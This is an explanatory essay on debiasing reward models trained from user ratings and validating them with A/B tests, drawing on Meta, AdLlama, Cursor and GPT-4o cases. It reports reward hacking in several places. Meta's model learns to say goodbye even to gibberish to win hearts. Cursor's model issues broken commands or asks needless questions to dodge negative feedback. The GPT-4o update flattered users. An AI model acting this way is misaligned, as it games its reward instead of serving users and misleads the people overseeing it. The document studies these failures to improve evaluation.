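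In *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations*, Li, Xiao and colleagues tested how much a small random sample can help recommender systems, using the Yahoo songs and the simulated coat store. They used 311,704 self-chosen and 2,700 random song ratings, and 6,960 self-chosen and 232 random coat ratings. They chose each method's settings with further random samples of the same sizes, and tested on the remaining random ratings.

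An earlier method, AutoDebias, uses the random ratings to tune its models of who rates and what the missing ratings would be. Li and colleagues add an extra weight wᵢ for each self-chosen rating. For the version with propensity weights, they choose weights that satisfy

Σ wᵢℓᵢ / π̂ᵢ = average loss on the random ratings,

where ℓᵢ is the loss on a self-chosen rating and π̂ᵢ is its estimated propensity. They keep the weights as even as this condition allows, and alternate between updating the weights and updating the prediction model.

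The table reports NDCG@5, which measures how well a model ranks the items at the top of each person's list. A perfect ranking scores 1.

| Training method | Songs | Coats |
|---|---|---|
| Self-chosen ratings only | 0.550 | 0.500 |
| Self-chosen and random ratings merged | 0.554 | 0.503 |
| Self-chosen ratings with propensity weights | 0.549 | 0.509 |
| AutoDebias | 0.645 | 0.522 |
| AutoDebias with the extra weights | 0.670 | 0.544 |

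Merging the ratings barely helped, just as it would barely help with styles A and B. Training on the random ratings alone gave the worst results, because the model overfitted such a small sample. Using them to correct the larger dataset worked much better for songs and somewhat better for coats. The new method also outperformed the other methods with random samples of 1% to 10% of the available random ratings. At 1%, one older method did worse than a model that ignored the random ratings.

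In reward model training, the extra weights can correct the wrong ratings, because the balancing condition constrains only the average loss and many sets of weights satisfy it. Repeating the step as the predictions change probably reduces this problem, but the paper proves only that suitable weights exist, not that the procedure finds them. A team that knows which features affect its rating offset can correct for those features directly.

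### Sensitivity analysis without an experiment

A team with no randomized ratings can't estimate the offset, but it can calculate how large the offset would have to be to change its conclusion. Let K be the ratio of satisfied to dissatisfied users' rating rates for A, divided by the same ratio for B. Then

true lead of A = lead in the log − log K.

The lead in the log is 0.61, so B is actually better if K exceeds e^0.61 (1.84). The table shows what other values would imply, including the effect on training when β is 0.5.

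| K | True lead of A | Correct change in the odds of writing A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.97 | × 6.9 |
| 1 | 0.61 | × 3.4 |
| 1.5 | 0.20 | × 1.5 |
| 1.84 | 0 | × 1 |
| 2.5 | −0.31 | × 0.54 |

Satisfied users are three times as likely as dissatisfied ones to rate A, and twice as likely to rate B. The actual K is therefore 1.5, which leaves A ahead but removes two-thirds of its apparent lead. Allowing for sampling error in the log lowers the threshold for a reversal slightly, from 1.84 to 1.76.

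The team can't learn the real K from the threshold alone. De Bartolomeis and colleagues make the same point about critical values for confounding, which depend only on the observational data and can be far from the true strength. The team needs outside evidence, and the best source is probably its own past experiments on similar contrasts. If those gave values of K between 0.7 and 1.4, the team could be fairly confident that A is better. But A's true lead could still be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.97, so the factor by which the odds should change could be anywhere from 1.7 to 6.9. This evidence may be enough to choose a style for the product, but not to set a reward.

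Morandi and Viswanathan's assumption that dissatisfied users rate more often in general doesn't narrow this range, because a pattern that affects A and B equally cancels out of K.

If the log also has unmeasured confounding, the two errors multiply. Suppose K is 1.5 and confounding inflates A's odds of approval relative to B's by a factor of 1.3. The combined factor is then 1.95, which is enough to reverse the ranking, although neither error would reverse it alone.

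The same calculation can help a team decide which contrast to test first. A style that leads by only 0.10 in the log loses its advantage once K exceeds 1.11, so a small difference in who clicks could reverse the ranking.

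## Checking the trained model in a live A/B test

A corrected reward is still a prediction, and it may be badly wrong for kinds of responses that rarely appear in the log or the experiment. Training a language model on it favors whichever responses score highest, including those kinds. The last check is therefore to randomly assign users to the newly trained model or the old one and compare the outcomes.

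The choice of outcome matters a lot here. In the earlier case, satisfied users rate style A 2% of the time and style B 3%, so the worse style looks better in the log. The old model writes in the two styles equally often, and β is 0.5.

| Model | Responses in style A | Thumbs-up per 100,000 messages | Users satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | 1,425 | 57.5% |
| Trained on the log | 40% | 1,470 | 57.0% |
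| Trained on the true reward | 60% | 1,380 | 58.0% |

An A/B test scored by volunteered thumbs-up would rank these three models in reverse order. Solicited ratings would get the order right if nearly everyone answered, but the team would need about 38,000 answers per model to reliably detect the 1-point difference between the two trained models. Comparing styles A and B directly takes only about 1,500 answers per style, because each trained model still writes a mixture of both, which dilutes the difference. A live test of the whole model is therefore a poor way to find a small bias, though it is better at catching large effects that nobody thought to look for.

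### Meta's Love reactions

Han and colleagues started with logged reactions and finished with a live test. To choose a signal, they first checked how well hearts (which Meta calls Love reactions), thumbs-up and thumbs-down predicted whether a new user of Meta's chatbot would still be active 8 to 14 days after first using it. Hearts had the strongest positive link to continued activity, after adjusting for variables such as how many prompts the person sent on the first day.

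The reward model was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that read up to ten turns of a conversation and predicted whether the last response would get a heart. Because hearts are rare, the researchers oversampled them until they made up 10% of the million training examples. This raises the predicted log-odds of a heart by about 4.7 for every response, so it doesn't change how the model ranks them. On 5,000 later conversations, the model distinguished responses with hearts from those without with an AUC of 0.85.

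Before training anything on these scores, Han and colleagues tested them against ten past versions of Meta's chat model, none of which Meta had trained directly for hearts. They averaged the scores of each version's responses to the same 10,000 prompts, then compared the averages with the changes Meta had seen in A/B tests in how often users left hearts. The correlation was 0.95. With ten versions, the 95% interval is roughly 0.80 to 0.99, so the correlation is strong even at the low end. This is much better evidence than accuracy on held-out log entries, because a reward model that had only learned which users like to leave hearts could not have predicted what happened when Meta changed the chat model and kept the mix of users the same.

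They then trained three versions of a larger Llama 3 model with rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts, changing only the weight on hearts. Meta randomly assigned users to one of the three, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with a heart | 0.100% | 0.110% | 0.128% |
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
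| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Predicted helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The reported p-values are 0.034 for the smaller gain and about 4 × 10⁻⁹ for the larger one. Both assume that prompts are independent, but Meta randomized users, and one user can send many prompts. If repeat messages from the same users raised the variance by 17%, the smaller gain would no longer be significant at the 5% level. The larger gain would still be significant even if the variance were eight times as high.

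The growing number of goodbyes is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to encourage. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart in the training data. The version with the largest weight on hearts repeatedly said goodbye in reply to gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

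Goodbyes probably explain little of the 28% gain. If a message with "bye" gets twice the average number of hearts, raising the share of such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% increases hearts by only about 2%. Most of the rest may come from tone, which became noticeably more cheerful. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

Ending conversations early could have raised the heart rate in another way, because Meta counted hearts per prompt. If a conversation gets the same number of hearts but lasts eight prompts instead of ten, the rate goes up by 25%. Counting hearts per assigned user would avoid this.

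The 0.95 correlation and the 28% gain show that the reward model can predict hearts and that training on it produces more of them, but not that users were more satisfied. In the original two-style example, style A collects 64% more thumbs-up than style B but satisfies only 9% more users, and a reward model could predict the 64% difference perfectly. A's friendly ending resembles the "bye, sending love!" that Meta's model picked up. To measure satisfaction, Meta would have had to ask for ratings on randomly chosen messages from each version.

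Han and colleagues call hearts a proxy and do not claim to optimize satisfaction directly. They warn that the score mainly captures positive tone and is poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones. They recommend using the score to block releases only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety. The falling helpfulness score supports their caution, although it is itself a prediction of what expert annotators would prefer.

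### Clicks on ads and edits to code

Some products can record an outcome for every user, not just those who volunteer an opinion. Facebook, for example, records whether each person who saw an ad clicked on it. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a model trained using these clicks to suggest new versions of an advertiser's text.

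Click data is confounded, though it doesn't have the problem of selective rating. An ad for a restaurant and an ad for a house will have different click rates whatever their wording. The researchers therefore compared texts that the same advertiser had written for an ad while keeping the image, title and targeting the same. Anything the two texts shared could not explain the difference in their click rates. The text with the higher click rate counted as the preferred one. This gave about 7 million pairs, with at least 2,000 views of each text.

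Jiang and colleagues conclude that any difference in clicks within a pair comes from the text. That conclusion seems slightly too strong. Although the two texts have the same target audience, Meta's system automatically favors the versions that perform best, so it may show one text to more receptive people, or at a better time of day, than the other. Splitting the views between the two texts at random would fix this.

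The reward model picked the better text in only 57% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Noisy labels lower this measured accuracy. If two texts have true click rates of 3.0% and 3.2% and each gets 2,000 views, the better one gets more clicks only about 64% of the time, so even a perfect model would score only about 64% on such pairs. A weak signal also leaves more room for reward hacking. After enough training, AdLlama's text became repetitive or irrelevant even though its reward could still be increased, so the researchers chose an earlier version using a second reward model and a small number of human judgments.

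For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or an older model trained to imitate curated examples. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click rate (95% interval roughly 0.7% to 13%), with clicks on about 3.3% of views compared with 3.1% for the older model. They also created 18.5% more versions of their ads, though no more ads overall.

This is good evidence that giving advertisers the new tool increased their click rate. It doesn't isolate the effect of AdLlama's wording, because advertisers could edit or ignore the suggestions and the click rate covered text they had written themselves. Part of the gain could also have come from giving Meta's delivery system more versions to choose from. Advertisers ultimately want sales, but Jiang and colleagues used clicks because purchases are too rare to measure precisely. Text that drew clicks with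 exaggerated promises but led to no sales could therefore still have counted as a success.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its coding model on live user interactions and can produce a new version about every five hours. The developer site daily.dev, summarizing the company's account, reports that in an A/B test the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.3% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.1%. Keeping an edit is probably a better sign of benefit than leaving a heart, because the programmer has to keep working with the code.

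But the training also taught Cursor's model ways to avoid negative feedback. It sometimes issued broken commands, which received no negative reward, or asked unnecessary questions instead of making an edit, which left the user with no edit to reject. This is a form of selective rating in which the model's behavior, as well as the user's, determines which cases get a label. A team can detect it by counting every request assigned to each model, including those that never led to an edit.

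### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Before the GPT-4o update reached everyone, it had done well both in OpenAI's usual A/B test and in tests on fixed prompts.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. OpenAI had discussed this risk before but had no test for it in its launch process. It launched the update because of the favorable numbers, despite a few subjective doubts, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

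The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test supports the claim that people who tried the update liked it as a whole. It can't show how much the new thumbs-based reward contributed, because the update also changed other things, including how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A third group with every change except the thumbs reward would have isolated that reward's effect, much as Meta's three versions isolated the effect of hearts.

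OpenAI has since said that it will block launches over problems with a model's behavior even when A/B tests look good. It also planned tests for sycophancy and an early trial phase for users who opt in. The average ratings from these volunteers won't represent all users, but volunteers can describe a fault that wouldn't show up in an average.

### A confounded label or a poor outcome measure?

Confounding can't explain why the GPT-4o test looked good, because OpenAI assigned the model at random. Selective rating may have contributed. Many people may also have enjoyed responses that weren't good for them, in which case the ratings accurately measured their enjoyment but not whether the responses benefited them.

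The potential outcomes introduced at the start distinguish a confounded label from a poor outcome measure. Let Y(A) be the rating a user would give right after reading response A, and let V(A) be the benefit the team cares about, such as whether the advice turned out well. The label is confounded if the average difference in logged ratings between A and B differs from E[Y(A) − Y(B)] because of who saw which response. The outcome measure is poor if E[Y(A) − Y(B)] is a bad guide to E[V(A) − V(B)]. Randomizing responses removes the confounding but doesn't make ratings a better measure of benefit.

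Suppose one answer to the ibuprofen question is not to worry, and another is that the combination can raise blood pressure or strain the kidneys, so it's worth asking a pharmacist. Each user sees one of the two answers at random and rates it. Of those who see the reassuring answer, 80% rate it positively, compared with 60% for the careful one. A month later, 55% of those who got the reassuring answer say the advice served them well, compared with 75% of those who got the careful one.

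The log and the experiment both show a 20-point lead for reassurance, so Liu and Xie's test finds no gap between them, however much data the team collects. A correction based on solicited thumbs doesn't change the reward either. Only the later question shows that the careful answer is better by 20 points. No statistical method could have found this in the immediate ratings, because the team first had to decide that the later judgment was the one that mattered.

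### Ratings and later benefits in recent experiments

Several experiments published in 2026 measured both how people rated an AI system and how well they did with it. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, a Microsoft Research study by Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), 297 people wrote two business briefs with an AI assistant. For the first brief, about half, chosen at random, also had panels with questions about their goal and their reader, followed by help breaking the task into parts. Nobody had the panels for the second brief.

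People with the panels scored 0.09 points higher on their first brief, on a scale from 1 to 4, and still scored 0.07 points higher on the second. Three days later, 65% of them could recall the topic of the first brief, compared with 46% of those without them. But they had rated the assistant 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale and felt less in control. A company that trained or designed its assistant to maximize helpfulness ratings would have removed the panels.

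The low ratings may have been reasonable. People with the panels spent 28 minutes on the first brief instead of 16, and someone with other work to do might think a slightly better text wasn't worth the extra 12 minutes. The quality score doesn't include that time, so it is an incomplete measure of benefit too.

The evidence on quality is also firmer than the evidence on memory. A language model graded the briefs, and its scores agreed only moderately with human scores. But human raters who read 107 of the briefs found an even larger advantage for the panels. Only 159 people took the memory test, which gave credit for naming the topic of either brief. Kewenig and colleagues did not preregister the study. They randomized an interface rather than a style of response, so the experiment shows that ratings and performance can move in opposite directions, but not how often this would happen in reward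 model training.

Two other experiments changed the responses themselves. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used hidden instructions to create four versions of one model and randomly assigned people to them. In public policy discussions with 200 participants, the version told to put accuracy before agreement got an average satisfaction rating of 3.76 out of 5, while the model without special instructions got 4.41. On separate factual questions, where a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the accuracy-first version ended up right 82% of the time and the ordinary one 60%.

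The study doesn't show that people prefer to be misled, because it measured accuracy and satisfaction in different tasks. The instructions also changed the model's tone as well as how often it agreed, so participants may have disliked its tone. When the four versions gave another 198 people feedback on emails, the final emails were about equally good. The versions told to flatter also got no higher ratings than the ordinary model, perhaps because that model already agreed with users so often.

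Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed people for longer. They randomly assigned 1,364 participants to four groups. For three weeks, three groups discussed personal matters every other day with a chatbot that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them, while the fourth used no chatbot. Participants with the affirming chatbot consistently found the conversations more helpful, but they reported slightly less satisfaction with their real-life social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They did not spend less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues had preregistered the satisfaction measure only as exploratory.

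Side-by-side choices would not have exposed the problem. In a separate study, 500 people tried all three chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the affirming one. In earlier experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people similarly placed 6% to 9% more trust in a flattering model, although it harmed their judgment.

High immediate ratings can also accompany later benefits. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) reports that people made more progress after setting goals with a chatbot. The chatbot also got the best immediate ratings, with an average recommendation score of 6.83, compared with 5.47 for a written questionnaire and 4.73 for a control condition. Two weeks later, the chatbot was still ahead of the control, but by a smaller margin.

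Timing may explain some of the disagreement. In Anthropic's conversation logs, *Who's in Charge?* found more thumbs-up than usual where Claude could have distorted a user's judgment, for instance by scripting personal messages word for word. Ratings were lower than usual where there were signs that users had acted against their own values, such as sending a scripted message and regretting it. This evidence is observational, and low ratings are expected in the second group because the researchers identified those cases partly by expressions of regret. It still suggests asking for some ratings after users have had time to see the consequences.

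### How far to trust a short-term signal

The best argument for hearts, thumbs and clicks is that the alternatives are slow, rare or hard to interpret. Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals, such as whether users return, are much harder to predict from a response. People also drop out before a follow-up, as nearly half did in the Microsoft study. An imperfect short-term signal can still be useful. OpenAI still considers thumbs-down informative because it usually means something went wrong. If a model suddenly starts giving broken answers, its approval will probably fall within hours.

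A long-term measure isn't necessarily better than a short-term one. Companies often use return visits as a sign of lasting satisfaction, but people may return out of habit or dependence. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned daily ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for a time. If people feel less lonely when they stop using a product, rewarding a model for bringing them back could make them lonelier.

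The case for a proxy is usually weakest in the evidence linking it to the benefit. Meta chose hearts partly because people who left them were more likely to return, but this compares different kinds of people. Suppose each user sends one message, and 20% of users are enthusiasts. Enthusiasts leave a heart 0.4% of the time, and 80% of them return. Everyone else leaves a heart 0.025% of the time, and 30% of them return. Then 70% of the people who leave a heart return, compared with 40% of all users. If a more cheerful model doubled how often everyone leaves hearts without affecting why people return, 40% of users would still return. Han and colleagues adjusted for early activity, which should capture some of this enthusiasm but probably not all.

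Training can also break a real connection between a logged signal and the quality of a conversation. A goodbye in Meta's log was a reasonable sign that a conversation had gone well, because people tend to say goodbye when they have what they came for. After the model learned to say goodbye unprompted, a goodbye was no longer much evidence that the conversation had gone well.

A more convincing way to validate a proxy is to compare effects across many randomized tests. Han and colleagues compared predicted scores with live heart rates for ten model versions. A team could do the same with hearts and a later outcome, such as a rating requested a week afterwards or whether the user's code still works. If versions that gain more hearts also do better on the later outcome, hearts are a usable proxy for similar changes, but they may still fail for a new kind of change. For example, if no model in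 ten past tests flattered its users, those tests can't show whether hearts would still track the later outcome for a model that does.

Until it has such a record, a team can use immediate ratings to reject a bad model quickly, but it should wait for other evidence before approving a model trained on those same ratings. To get that evidence, the team should keep a random group of users on the old model for several weeks and follow up with users of both models. Meta's design would suit this well because it included several weights on hearts, so the team could choose the weight with the best later outcomes, even if another produced more hearts.
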